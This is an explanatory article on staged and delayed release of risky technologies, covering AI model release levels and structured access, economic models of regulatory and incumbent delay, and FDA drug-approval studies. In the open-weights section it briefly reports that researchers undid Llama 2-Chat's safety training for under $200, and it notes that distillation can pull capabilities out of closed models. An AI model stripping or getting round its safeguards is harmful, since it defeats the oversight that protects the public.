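# Staged and delayed release of dangerous technologies: why institutions delay, and how release decisions are made

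## What staged and delayed release mean

New technologies usually reach the public some time after they first work. Delayed release is the general name for that gap, whether someone chose it, a rule imposed it, or no one involved had a reason to hurry. Staged release is a narrower term, and means that a developer makes the technology available in steps, by version, user, function or date, and uses what happens at each step to decide on the next. If a company launches in America in March and in Europe in June because its translators were late, it has delayed its European release but not staged it, since nothing it learns from the American launch could change the European one.

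Both practices matter most where a technology can do serious damage. Laboratories that make DNA to order, for instance, screen the orders because a customer could in theory want the DNA for a weapon. Since 2019, developers of general-purpose AI models have faced the same questions about who should be allowed to use their technology, when, and in what form. These models learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can then write, code and answer questions across many subjects.

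### From discovery to open weights

Most technologies are discovered when somebody shows that they work. The point of discovery is less clear with AI, because a developer has to train a model and then test it to find out what it can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, uses the term "emergent capabilities" for abilities that arise unexpectedly during training and are hard to predict, even for someone who knows the whole training set-up. A finished model can therefore have a dangerous ability that nobody has looked for yet.

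The next stage is internal use, which Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it, where it already does useful work. Staff often get versions with fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" models that comply with any request. Outsiders see almost nothing of this because no customers or journalists are using the product. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) disputes the definition. It counts a model as internally deployed if the model does privileged work inside a laboratory, such as AI research or maintaining infrastructure, even when the public can use the same model. It proposes the term "unreleased models" for those that only the developer can access.

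"Unreleased" is the more useful word for measuring a delay, but it doesn't specify when the delay begins. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), some models never leave the company, while Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appear to have been used internally before their public release. Those models could be said to "work" from the end of training, from when staff began to rely on them, or from when the safeguards for outside users were ready, and each starting point gives a different length of delay.

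With limited access, selected people or organisations use the technology through a service that the developer controls and can withdraw. General availability begins when any ordinary customer can use it. An AI developer can still run the model on its own servers and let customers reach it through a web page or an API (application programming interface, which lets other software send requests). The developer can then block an account, add a filter or switch the model off.

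A developer gives up that control when it releases a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without permission. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, nobody can recall the copies people have already made, and the developer cannot make their owners install a fix. The safeguards are also easier to remove. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. An evaluation of the original model is therefore poor evidence about modified versions. Theft of the weights would have the same effects as releasing them.

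### Four ways of staging

A developer can release a weaker version first. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months of 2019, starting with the smallest, as Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues describe in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). A developer can also start with fewer users. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected firms access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) records that outside researchers had to use public models instead.

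A staged release can also start with fewer functions. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 through an API that only took queries. It could later add fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on one's own examples. Alternatively, the developer can choose a later release date. According to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), OpenAI reported six months of safety research, risk assessment and revision before it released GPT-4.

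Developers learn different things from each method. Releasing a weaker version shows how people use it, but that may be a poor guide to how they would use the stronger one, particularly if the dangerous ability appears only at full strength. Giving a small group access to the real model avoids this problem, but a developer who picks careful organisations will learn little about careless or malicious ones. Holding back a function allows the developer to test everything except that function. Postponing the release provides no evidence from outside users, so its value depends entirely on what the developer does in the meantime, which outsiders usually cannot check.

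### The gradient of release and structured access

People often argue about AI release as a choice between open and closed. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, replaced the pair with six levels, drawn from systems that developers had publicised between 2018 and 2022:

- fully closed, where nobody outside the developer can use any part of the system (DeepMind's Gopher);
- gradual or staged release (GPT-2);
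- hosted access, usually a simple page or chat window on the developer's servers (the image generator Midjourney);
- cloud or API access, which allows more research and still lets the developer track users and limit their requests (GPT-3);
- downloadable, where users get the model but may not get other parts, such as the training data;
- fully open, with every component available (BLOOM, a language model built by a community of over 1,000 researchers).

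The more open a release is, the better outsiders can audit and study the system, and the less the developer can control it. Closed release also has a drawback, according to Solaiman, because it concentrates power in the few organisations able to build such systems.

Unlike the other five levels in the list, which are positions on the gradient, staged release is a movement along it. Solaiman acknowledges that GPT-2 began as "staged" and would now count as "downloadable". Developers can also lose control of this process. Stability AI planned to offer its image model Stable Diffusion on its own servers before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked them 12 days after the hosted release. Gating, which means admitting only approved users, can be combined with hosted, API or downloadable access, but users may share passwords, screens or the files themselves.

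A system's place on the gradient also doesn't determine who can use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates availability from access, which depends on resources, ease of use and whether the system suits the user's purpose. At the prices given in the paper, running even a compressed version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on one's own machines took at least $200,000 of specialised chips. A closed model with a free chat page may reach far more people, including malicious people with no technical skill.

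*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) treats a model as both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which people can use. Structured access lets people use the tool without giving them enough information to rebuild it. The developer needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may do what with the system. To keep a model from being used for medical diagnosis, for example, the developer could remove medical text from the training data, or leave the model unchanged and turn away customers who want it for diagnosis. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around the use controls by altering the system or making their own version.

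Withholding part of the information is a poor substitute. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users either could not run it or found replacement code online and had the complete system. Shevlane also classes GPT-2 as selective disclosure, because model size is a crude control and the smaller versions were worse at harmless tasks as well as harmful ones.

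Structured access does not fully contain a model's capabilities either. Developers can train a "student" model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that distillation can spread advanced capabilities even from closed models. Limits on the number of queries slow distillation down.

One objection to structured access is that it gives power to a few companies. Shevlane replies that open release lets each user do as they like with the technology but gives users as a group no say over how others use it. Wide availability may also favour people who already have power. For example, an employee cannot use an AI surveillance system on their boss. This is a fair answer to the claim that openness is democratic in itself, but a weaker defence of the companies, because it relies on governments or independent bodies to set the terms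 of access, and the developer decides alone until they do.

### The Partnership on AI's categories and the frontier

Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, academics and civil-society groups, first issued its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* in 2023. The guidance describes four categories of release. Closed development limits a model to staff and a few outside testers. Restricted API and hosted access lets others use it under limits. Open access makes at least the weights public. A research release demonstrates a result that would need much more work before commercial use. This last category is defined by the purpose of the release, so it can overlap with the others.

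The stages of release fit these schemes roughly as follows.

| Stage | Who can use the model | What the developer can still undo | Level in Solaiman's gradient | Partnership on AI category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff | All use | Fully closed | Closed development |
| Limited access | Selected outsiders | Accounts, functions, the whole service | Hosted or API, gated | Closed development for a few testers, otherwise restricted API and hosted access |
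| General availability | Any ordinary customer | The same | Hosted or API, public | Restricted API and hosted access |
| Open weights | Anyone able to download and run it | Nothing, for copies already made | Downloadable or fully open | Open access |

The advice is stricter for more capable models, and strictest for frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. A model can therefore leave this class when a rival overtakes it, even if its abilities and potential for harm haven't changed. For frontier models, Partnership on AI recommends staged release and restricted access until the developer has shown that its safeguards are adequate. In a later checklist, it asks developers to try these models in limited, experimental settings before considering full deployment, and lists three ways to scale back or reverse a release: restrict the model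 to fewer uses, suspend it for repairs, or retire it. It also acknowledges that this kind of iteration has been little explored as a safeguard.

Many frontier developers have written safety frameworks, which are their own rules for what safeguards a model needs, given its capabilities, before they use or release it. Safeguards are required when a model reaches a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability. For example, a company might commit that if tests show a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon, it will keep the model from outside users until specified protections are working. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have frameworks built on thresholds. Toh and Jain object that such frameworks set out what the developer should do as capability rises but give little guidance on which people downstream should get the capability.

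### Why a useful technology can wait

A delay can have three sources. A developer may choose to delay because it thinks the technology could be dangerous, as OpenAI did with the larger versions of GPT-2. A rule may impose a delay, as in Kwon and Casper's example of American drug companies, which must submit detailed trial plans to the Food and Drug Administration before they begin testing. Or a delay may come from institutional friction, meaning the way organisations divide authority, information, rewards and blame. For example, a committee may meet twice a year, two legal departments may be unable to agree on a contract, or a firm may gain more from keeping a tool to itself than from releasing it.

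In practice, an institution may have several reasons for delaying a release, and may not state them all. According to Shevlane, OpenAI kept GPT-3 behind an API partly because it feared misuse and partly for commercial reasons. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected public release. Participants thought secrecy might speed up a company's own research, which would be a reason to withhold a model even if it weren't dangerous.

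Friction can hold back a technology even when releasing it would be both efficient and profitable. Release is efficient if its total benefits to everyone exceed its total costs, and profitable if the firm gains. Suppose a new medical test would, in a year, give patients benefits worth $80 million more than they pay for it and earn its maker $20 million in profit. There is a one-in-ten chance that a flaw appears in the first year of use and does $300 million of harm to patients, an expected cost of $30 million. The total benefits of $100 million exceed this expected cost, so release is efficient, and it is profitable because the maker gains.

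But the decision belongs to an official who would lose her job if the flaw did harm. She values the job at $500,000, so her expected loss from release is $50,000. She gains nothing if the release succeeds. She also loses nothing by studying for another year, because the patients who would have had better treatment never find out. So she waits, although even a study certain to remove the flaw would prevent only $30 million in expected harm and forgo $100 million in benefits. A reward of $70,000, one thousandth of the net gain from releasing now, would have changed her mind.

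Suppose instead that the possible harm is $1.5 billion. The expected cost is then $150 million, and release is no longer efficient, although it is still profitable for a maker who does not pay for the harm. A year of study that removed the flaw would be well worth $100 million. The official still compares $50,000 with zero and waits, and this time she is right to. Her own calculation is the same in both cases, so a delay alone does not show whether waiting was wise.

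### The two errors

Decision-makers can err by releasing something harmful or by withholding something useful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a version of this problem for policymakers as an "evidence dilemma", because acting before the evidence is in risks useless rules and waiting for it risks serious harm. Withholding a system can also do harm, though it is easy to mistake for a neutral choice. Solaiman includes the opportunities a group loses when it has no access to a system among the possible harms of AI.

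Releasing a harmful product and withholding a useful one are errors that differ in how easily people notice them and how far they can correct them. It is easier to identify the people harmed by a release than those a withheld product would have helped, most of whom don't know it themselves. A developer can release a withheld product later, although it can't recover the lost time. It can also shut down a hosted service after release, but it can do nothing about model weights that people have already downloaded. Waiting when in doubt is therefore a much better rule for publishing weights than for opening a trial to fifty hospitals.

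The effect of a delay also depends on who has to wait. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that a release can narrow the gap between well-resourced and constrained actors while raising the total amount of dangerous capability. But if a dangerous group already has another route to the same capability, withholding hardly slows that group and mainly burdens honest users. Analysts therefore ask about marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people can already do. The paper recommends that release committees record each class of actor affected, its chances of getting the capability with and without the release, and what evidence would reopen the decision. A single release can both exclude legitimate users and admit dangerous ones. For example, a company that admits only large firms to a tool for finding software flaws may shut out a small hospital that needs it,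 while a criminal gets in with someone else's password.

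## Theory: why regulators, courts and firms delay useful and profitable technologies

The official who held back the medical test would have been blamed if it failed, but did not bear the harm caused by waiting. Economists and political scientists have identified several other reasons people delay a technology even when its release would benefit society overall. The decision-maker may be a regulator, a firm that fears lawsuits, one of many patent owners, a company with an older product to protect, a ruler, or an ordinary user. Most of this work consists of models, which can show that a delay is possible under stated assumptions but not how long it lasts in practice.

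### Regulators and visible victims

Drug review is the standard example of why regulators delay useful technologies. A company cannot sell a new prescription drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The agency takes the blame if an approved drug hurts people, but rarely for deaths that earlier approval would have prevented.

*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, from a website critical of the agency, quotes a former reviewer, Miller, whose supervisor agreed that the evidence for a drug was compelling but still refused to sign. The supervisor worried that a quick approval would look bad if the drug later caused harm. Miller gives the 1976 swine flu vaccine, which prevented influenza but temporarily paralysed a small number of people, as an example of the kind of error such officials fear. This is one man's recollection, so we can't infer from it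 how often supervisors reason this way.

In *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004), the regulator is neutral about risk but guards its reputation for protecting the public, which brings it political support, wider powers and good staff. For example, the FDA's decision not to approve thalidomide helped it gain more discretion under a 1962 law. Approving a dangerous drug would damage this reputation, and withdrawing the drug later would not fully repair it, so the regulator treats approval as nearly irreversible.

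While it waits, the regulator observes patients in trials. Carpenter writes the harm observed by time t as X(t) = μt + σz(t), where μ is the true rate at which the drug harms people, z(t) is random noise and σ sets the size of the noise. The simplest estimate of μ is X(t)/t, and its typical error is σ/√t. An error of 20 patients per year after one year of trials falls to 10 after four years and 5 after sixteen, so each extra month improves the estimate less than the month before. The regulator approves only when the benefit of approval exceeds the expected damage to its reputation plus the value of what it could still learn. It will therefore wait for a while even when a drug already looks worth approving.

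Carpenter's regulator waits to learn more, but the risk of blame can be reason enough to wait even when there is nothing left to learn. Miller's supervisor, for example, already thought the evidence was good enough. In Carpenter's model, some delays also have little to do with danger. A regulator already knows a lot about a firm that submits many drugs, so it approves that firm's products sooner, even if the firm's safety record is worse than average. The first drug for a disease with well-organised patients is approved faster than later ones, even when the later ones are known improvements. A start-up with a single product may not survive a wait that an established company can easily absorb.

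The pressure to delay weakens when the delay becomes visible. People with AIDS made it visible by organising, and deadlines can do the same. In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), Carpenter explains that when a review deadline comes up, investors, financial analysts and patient groups all comment, and the FDA fears their criticism more than any financial penalty. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that the agency's decisions cluster just before its deadlines. Deadlines make an agency decide sooner without giving it more evidence.

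### Paying for the harm and keeping part of the benefit

A court can delay a product without hearing a case about it, because the maker's lawyers will estimate the damages it would have to pay. Suppose no regulator blocks the medical test from the earlier example, but the maker must pay for any harm. The maker would earn only $20 million of the test's $100 million in benefits and expect to pay $30 million in damages, so it would lose money by releasing the test now. If a cheap year-long study could remove the flaw, the maker would do the study first. Waiting is more profitable for the maker, but it costs society as a whole at least $70 million.

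This effect is stronger when the maker gets a smaller share of the benefit. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gives a reason to expect that share to be smaller for major inventions. An inventor who makes production slightly cheaper can charge producers a royalty equal to the whole saving, so customers pay the same price as before. If the saving is very large, the inventor earns most by letting the price fall, so customers get part of the gain.

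Liability causes no delay if the maker can raise its price enough to keep $30 million of the $100 million. It also causes none if courts make only careless firms pay and the maker can show that it took reasonable care. Insurance doesn't help much, because a fair premium for this risk would also be $30 million.

Regulators act before anyone is hurt, while courts act afterwards and leave the decision about release to the firm. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four considerations for choosing between them: whether the firm or the authorities know more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for all the harm, whether victims would actually sue, and what each system costs to run. Liability works well for a wealthy company that understands its product much better than any official could and whose victims would know whom to sue. In the paper's 1983 working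 version, Shavell favours direct regulation for activities with significant hazards to health or the environment.

### Too many owners

A technology may also need permission from many people at once. As *Patents in the Knowledge-Based Economy* (2003) recounts, Heller and Eisenberg argued in 1998 that biomedical research had become vulnerable to a "tragedy of the anticommons", in which so many owners can keep others from using a resource that it goes to waste. They were worried about patents on research tools, meaning anything that scientists use to discover a drug, a treatment or a diagnostic test.

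Suppose 100 laboratories want a tool, and the most each would pay is spread evenly between $0 and $100,000. If one company owns all the rights, it does best by charging $50,000. Fifty laboratories buy the tool, and the company earns $2.5 million. If the rights are instead divided among four owners who set their fees separately, each does best by charging $20,000 when the others do the same. The tool then costs $80,000, only 20 laboratories buy it, and the owners earn $1.6 million in total. If one owner cut its fee to $10,000, ten more laboratories would buy the tool, but that owner's income would fall from $400,000 to $300,000, and most of the benefit would go to the other three.

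So the owners lose money as a group and 30 laboratories go without the tool, even though nobody has made a mistake. Bargaining adds to the delay because the last owner to sign can demand the most, so each owner wants to sign last.

The problem disappears if the owners put their patents into a pool and sell a single licence. They are more likely to do this if there are few of them and they expect to do business with each other again. Researchers can also invent a way around a patent or quietly ignore it. If they do neither, they have to wait until the patents expire.

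### Incumbents and the replacement effect

A single owner with full control may hold back an improvement because the owner already earns money from what it would replace. Economists call this the replacement effect. The idea comes from Arrow, who compared a monopolist whose market no one else can enter with an inventor who licenses a new method to competing producers.

Suppose a monopolist sells a component that costs $60 to make. Buyers would take 100,000 if it were free, and 1,000 fewer for each dollar added to the price. The monopolist maximizes its profit by charging $80, at which it sells 20,000 and earns $400,000. If a new method cut the production cost to $50, the monopolist would charge $75, sell 25,000 and earn $625,000, so the method is worth $225,000 to it. In a competitive industry, the price would have started at $60, with sales of 40,000. An inventor could collect a $10 royalty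 on each sale, for a total of $400,000.

If the method costs $300,000 to introduce, the inventor introduces it and the monopolist doesn't. Yet if the monopolist had introduced it, buyers would have gained about $112,500 from the lower price, bringing the total gain to $337,500, which is more than the cost.

Arrow's result simplifies for a large enough improvement. The monopolist gains P′ − P, where P is its old profit and P′ its profit with the new method, while the inventor gains P′. Cutting the cost of the component to $10, for example, is worth $1,625,000 to the monopolist and $2,025,000 to the inventor. The $400,000 difference is the profit the monopolist was already earning. This gap is largest in dollars for major inventions but largest in proportion for minor ones. Replacement therefore better explains why a firm neglects modest improvements than why it withholds a breakthrough.

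Arrow was writing about the incentive to invent. Once a firm has finished an invention, it has already spent the research money. If launching cost nothing, even the monopolist would launch, because it would earn $625,000 instead of $400,000. Replacement can delay a finished product only if launching it has further costs, such as building a new factory. The monopolist may then reasonably wait until the old factory wears out.

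The argument also assumes that no rival can launch the better product. If one could, the incumbent would lose its old profit whether or not it held back. *Product Innovation Incentives* points out that Arrow's monopolist is "unconcerned with preemption", and finds that the result can reverse when the invention is a new product rather than a cheaper way of making the old one. In its model, a monopolist that can sell both products has a stronger incentive to innovate than a newcomer competing with the old product's seller if and only if the new product is of higher quality.

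Arrow also describes a reason for secrecy that applies to newcomers as well. A buyer can't judge what a piece of information is worth until he has seen it, and by then he has it for nothing. Anyone who buys it can copy and resell it. Without legal protection, the owner can profit securely only by using the information in its own business, even if other firms could make better use of it.

### Groups that would lose power

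Monopolists and patent owners delay technologies to protect their income, but Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* that economic losses rarely explain why a whole society fails to adopt a technology. They begin by comparing railways in 1850, when the United States had 14,518 km of track, Britain 9,797 and Germany 5,856, while the Habsburg empire had 1,357 and the Russian empire 501.

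Many people who lose income to a new technology lack the power to stop it. The Luddites, skilled weavers who lost their work to machines, tried and failed. A group strong enough to block a technology could usually do better by allowing it and taxing the proceeds. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that the groups with a reason to block a technology are those that have power and expect to lose it if the technology is adopted. Promising to compensate them doesn't help, because once they have lost power they can't make anyone keep the promise.

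In their model, a monopolist also rules the country, and a rival has a better technology. In slightly simplified notation, the ruler blocks the rival if

(q − s)T + P − sR > C

Here q is the ruler's chance of staying in power if it blocks the technology, and s is its chance if it doesn't. T is what it collects from citizens while in power, P is its profit from the old technology, R is the most it could raise by taxing the rival, and C is the cost of blocking. None of these terms measures the technology's danger to the public. Suppose T is 100, P is 20, R is 30 and C is 10. If the ruler is secure either way, q and s are both 1 and the left side is 20 − 30 = −10, so the ruler lets the rival in and taxes it. If the ruler has a 90% chance of survival when it blocks the technology and only 50% when it allows it, the left side is 40 + 20 − 15 = 45, so the ruler blocks it.

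Acemoglu and Robinson interpret nineteenth-century Europe this way. British landowners had the House of Lords to protect them, and the German landed nobility allied with the industrialists. Neither group tried to stop industry, although it would eventually reduce their rents. Austria-Hungary's rulers feared that railways would spread revolution. Russia's rulers feared that industry would bring political change, and reconsidered only after losing the Crimean War. Acemoglu and Robinson call their explanation for these differences speculative. Four countries are too few to test it, since they also differed in wealth and many other ways.

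In Acemoglu and Robinson's later, narrower model, from *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2002), rulers block a technology when they face little competition but still feel threatened. Highly entrenched rulers don't need to block it, and those with strong competitors are unlikely to. The models are about governments, but something similar may happen inside a company or a profession, such as when a department head resists a tool that would make the department unnecessary.

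### Users who wait for one another

Customers sometimes don't adopt a new product even when the seller is willing and nobody blocks it. Many products are worth more when other people use compatible ones. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, study what happens when the old product already has owners, its "installed base", who can only move to the new one gradually.

In a simple example, many hospitals share patient records. The old software is worth $20,000 a year to each hospital on its own, plus up to $80,000 for exchanging records, in proportion to the share of other hospitals using it. The new software is worth $60,000 on its own, plus up to $80,000 for exchange in the same way. Each hospital gets $100,000 if all use the old software and would get $140,000 if all used the new. But the first to switch has nobody to exchange records with and gets $60,000, so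 it is $40,000 worse off until others follow.

Once a quarter of the hospitals have switched, both systems are worth $80,000, and after that the new one is worth more. The length of the delay therefore depends on which hospitals will switch first and bear the loss. Farrell and Saloner call this result "excess inertia". A maker that foresees it may postpone the launch. The seller of the old system can make it worse, because in their model a temporary price cut can keep a new product out permanently.

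The inertia goes away if a converter lets the two systems exchange records, if one buyer controls a quarter of the hospitals, or if the maker pays the early adopters. The opposite error is also possible, because hospitals that switch ignore the loss to those left behind, whose software is then worth only $20,000. If many hospitals can't afford to switch, the change may do more harm than good, which Farrell and Saloner call "excess momentum".

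### What pushes release too early

The stranded hospitals are an example of harm from someone else's decision. The maker of the more dangerous version of the medical test ought to wait, because the expected harm of $150 million exceeds the benefits. But suppose the victims are outsiders who can't trace their injuries to the test. Nobody sues, so the maker has a financial incentive to release it, with an expected profit of $20 million and an expected cost of zero.

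A firm may also be too small to pay for all the harm it causes. A maker with $100 million in assets can lose no more than that. A one-in-ten chance of losing everything is an expected loss of $10 million, so the maker releases the test to make the $20 million profit. A company with $2 billion in assets would expect to pay the full $150 million, and holds the same test back. With the milder flaw, which could do $300 million of harm, the large company expects to pay $30 million and still holds back, while the small one still releases. Releasing is the right choice in this case, but the small company makes it only because it can't pay for all the damage.

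*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) identifies two weaknesses of liability, which are that injurers may escape a lawsuit or may be unable to pay in full. The weakness of regulation is that regulators don't know enough about each risk to set the right level of safety. Neither is better in every case, and Shavell finds that using both is generally best. A government could also require small firms to insure themselves. But insurance weakens the motive for care unless the policyholder keeps part of the risk or the insurer can charge careless firms more, as Arrow observes of fire insurance.

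Competition can push a firm to release a product too early even if the firm would have to pay for any accidents. Suppose two firms have developed the same product for a market worth $80 million. If they launch together, they split the market, but if one launches a year earlier, it takes the whole market. A firm that launches without a year of testing faces $30 million in expected accident costs. Skipping the test then earns a firm $50 million instead of $40 million if its rival tests, and $10 million instead of nothing if its rival doesn't. Both firms therefore skip it and earn $10 million each, although each would have earned $40 million if both had tested.

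| | Rival tests first | Rival launches now |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests first | $40 million | $0 |
| Firm launches now | $50 million | $10 million |

The figures are the firm's own expected profit. Launching now pays $10 million more than testing, whatever the rival does. Both firms therefore launch, and each makes $10 million instead of the $40 million it would have made if both had tested. A promise to wait won't hold unless someone can enforce it, because each firm gains by breaking it.

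The outcome depends on how much of the damage the firms pay for. If each expected accidents to cost it $45 million, it would either gain $35 million or lose $5 million by launching now, and both would test first. A race is therefore most dangerous when most of the harm falls on outsiders or the firms are too poor to pay for it. A race also removes the replacement effect, because an incumbent can no longer protect its old profits by waiting. The threat of a rival can push an incumbent to release a harmless improvement it was holding back, but it can also take away time the incumbent needs for testing.

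### Telling the mechanisms apart

Four of the six mechanisms would delay a perfectly safe technology just as long as a dangerous one. The other two depend on the danger, but only on the part of it that could have consequences for the person deciding.

| Source of delay | Does more danger mean more delay? | What would shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's fear of blame | Yes, if people could trace the harm to the approval | Organised patients, a deadline |
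| Liability | Yes, up to what the firm could have to pay | A cap on damages, a higher price for the product |
| Many owners | No | A patent pool, the expiry of patents |
| Replacement of an older product | No | A rival that is ready to launch |
| Loss of political power | No | A secure position for the ruling group, a threat from abroad |
| Waiting for other users | No | A converter, a large buyer that moves first |

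Who benefits from a delay is poor evidence of what caused it. For example, large drug companies get faster approvals than small ones, and many economists have taken this as a sign that the industry controls the regulator. Carpenter shows that a neutral regulator would produce the same pattern because it knows the large companies better. The two explanations are "observationally equivalent", meaning that this evidence fits both equally well.

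The reason for a delay is easier to infer when one condition changes and the danger stays the same. If a firm releases a product within weeks of a competitor's announcement, without learning anything new about its safety, it was probably protecting its older product. If it releases after a legislature caps damages, it was worried about lawsuits. New safety data should speed up a regulator that was waiting for evidence, but would make little difference to patent owners arguing over royalties.

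Institutions' stated reasons are weaker evidence, because "we need more time for safety" is an acceptable thing to say in all six situations. One way to check an incumbent's claim is to look at its other products. If it readily sells equally risky products that don't compete with its existing ones, safety is unlikely to be the main reason for the delay.

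## Statistical studies: how long rules, secrecy and incumbents hold products back

To measure the effects of a delay, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. They do this by comparing the years before a rule with the years after it, products the rule covered with products it didn't, or one country with another. Much of the disagreement about their results is over whether the comparison was fair.

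### The 1962 drug amendments

Before 1962, the FDA had at most 180 days to block a new drug in the United States, and could do so only if the company had failed to show that it was safe. After the thalidomide scandal, Congress removed the time limit, required proof that a drug worked, and gave the agency control over clinical trials. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with a single active formula that nobody had sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

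Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tested whether something other than the law could explain the fall. He assumed that companies want a certain stock of drugs, N\*, which depends on how many prescriptions people buy and how much they spend on doctors. If N is the stock they already have, the number of new drugs in a year is n = k(N\* − N). Using data for 1948 to 1962, he estimated k at about 0.67, meaning companies closed about two-thirds of the gap each year. The equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, roughly 25 more than companies introduced. As a check, the United States can be compared with Britain. It introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

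Peltzman also estimated the value of the 25 drugs lost each year, since losing them would do no harm if they were useless. He used consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they did pay, and inferred it from how sales of new drugs varied with their price. One year's new drugs gave buyers a surplus of $51.9 million a year before the law and $9.9 million a year after it, a loss of $42 million a year. Drugs stay useful for many years, so this loss recurs. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a permanent loss of $42 million a year is equivalent to losing $420 million today, and each further year under the law added another loss of that size.

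He weighed this against the money that buyers no longer wasted on drugs that didn't work. He assumed that doctors and patients discover a drug's real value within four years. If companies had often fooled them before 1962, sales should have fallen as they learned. But drugs introduced in 1960–62 held 8.3% of their markets after both one year and four years. On this evidence, buyers had wasted only about $0.4 million on each year's new drugs during the drugs' first year on the market.

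Peltzman then tried a stricter test, using the American Medical Association's published opinions of each drug. He counted a drug as doubtful if the association questioned whether it worked or if a cheaper alternative seemed available. Sixteen of 80 drugs from 1960–62 were doubtful, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70. Even on pessimistic assumptions, the law saved buyers $100–150 million a year. He cut that figure by more than half because buyers tended to abandon the doubtful drugs. He finally estimated that the law cost consumers $300–400 million a year in lost benefits and about $50 million in higher prices, since older drugs faced less competition. After subtracting the savings, he compared the loss to a 5–10% tax on the $5 billion that Americans spent on prescriptions.

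The main weakness of these figures is that they leave out safety, which Peltzman treated in a companion study, so they would not include the benefit of preventing a second thalidomide disaster. The estimate of waste is also doubtful. Many illnesses pass without treatment, so a doctor whose patients recover may go on prescribing a useless drug for decades, and its sales could stay steady even though it doesn't work. Peltzman has some evidence against this, since the 16 doubtful drugs lost about 13% of their market share each year. The thalidomide scandal could also have made companies more cautious at the same time as the law did. The British comparison helps separate the two effects, because the scandal reached Britain too. Overall, the study is much better evidence that the law reduced the number of new drugs than that it did more harm than good.

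### Faster drug review and its safety cost

Thirty years later, in 1992, Congress passed the first of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts to speed up drug reviews. Drug companies pay fees to the FDA, and in return the agency aims to decide on most applications within six to ten months. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) used drug sales, review times and withdrawals to estimate that getting drugs to patients sooner gained producers $7–11 billion and consumers $7–20 billion, for a total of $14–31 billion. They estimated that this was equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life.

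To estimate the harm from faster reviews, they added up the harm from drugs that companies submitted under the first two acts and later withdrew as unsafe. They assumed that the faster reviews caused every withdrawal and that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody. Even then, the loss came to about 56,000 years of life, which they called an "extreme upper bound". In *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?*, Philipson and Sun (2007) put the safety cost at no more than $5.6–16.6 billion, against benefits of $18–31 billion.

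These assumptions seem generous to the critics of fast review, but the injury count came from reports that doctors, patients and companies chose to send to the FDA, and most bad reactions are never reported. One of the withdrawn drugs was Vioxx, a painkiller sold from 1999 to 2004 that raised the risk of heart attacks. The estimate based on those reports was about 1,350 deaths. Graham, Campen and colleagues (*The Lancet*, 2005) instead used the medical records of a large Californian health plan to compare patients on Vioxx with patients on other painkillers. They estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

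If 44% of those cases were fatal, the lower figure implies about 38,700 deaths. At 16 years of life lost per death, the total is more than 600,000 years, about eleven times the "extreme upper bound" for all the withdrawn drugs together. This total is also twice the highest estimate of the years of life that faster review saved.

Whether the user-fee programme did net good or harm therefore depends on how one counts the victims of a single drug. This doesn't prove that the fees did net harm. The estimate of deaths is a projection from one health plan to the whole country, and the FDA might have approved Vioxx under the old system too. A longer review would have helped only if the reviewers had used the time to get better evidence about heart attacks.

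Another way to test whether deadlines affect safety is to compare drugs by when the FDA approved them. If reviewers rush to meet a deadline, the drugs they approve just before it should turn out less safe. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter revised such a study after the FDA found mistakes in it, but stood by its conclusion. In the revised figures, the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 had a 15% chance of a later warning or other action over a severe safety problem.

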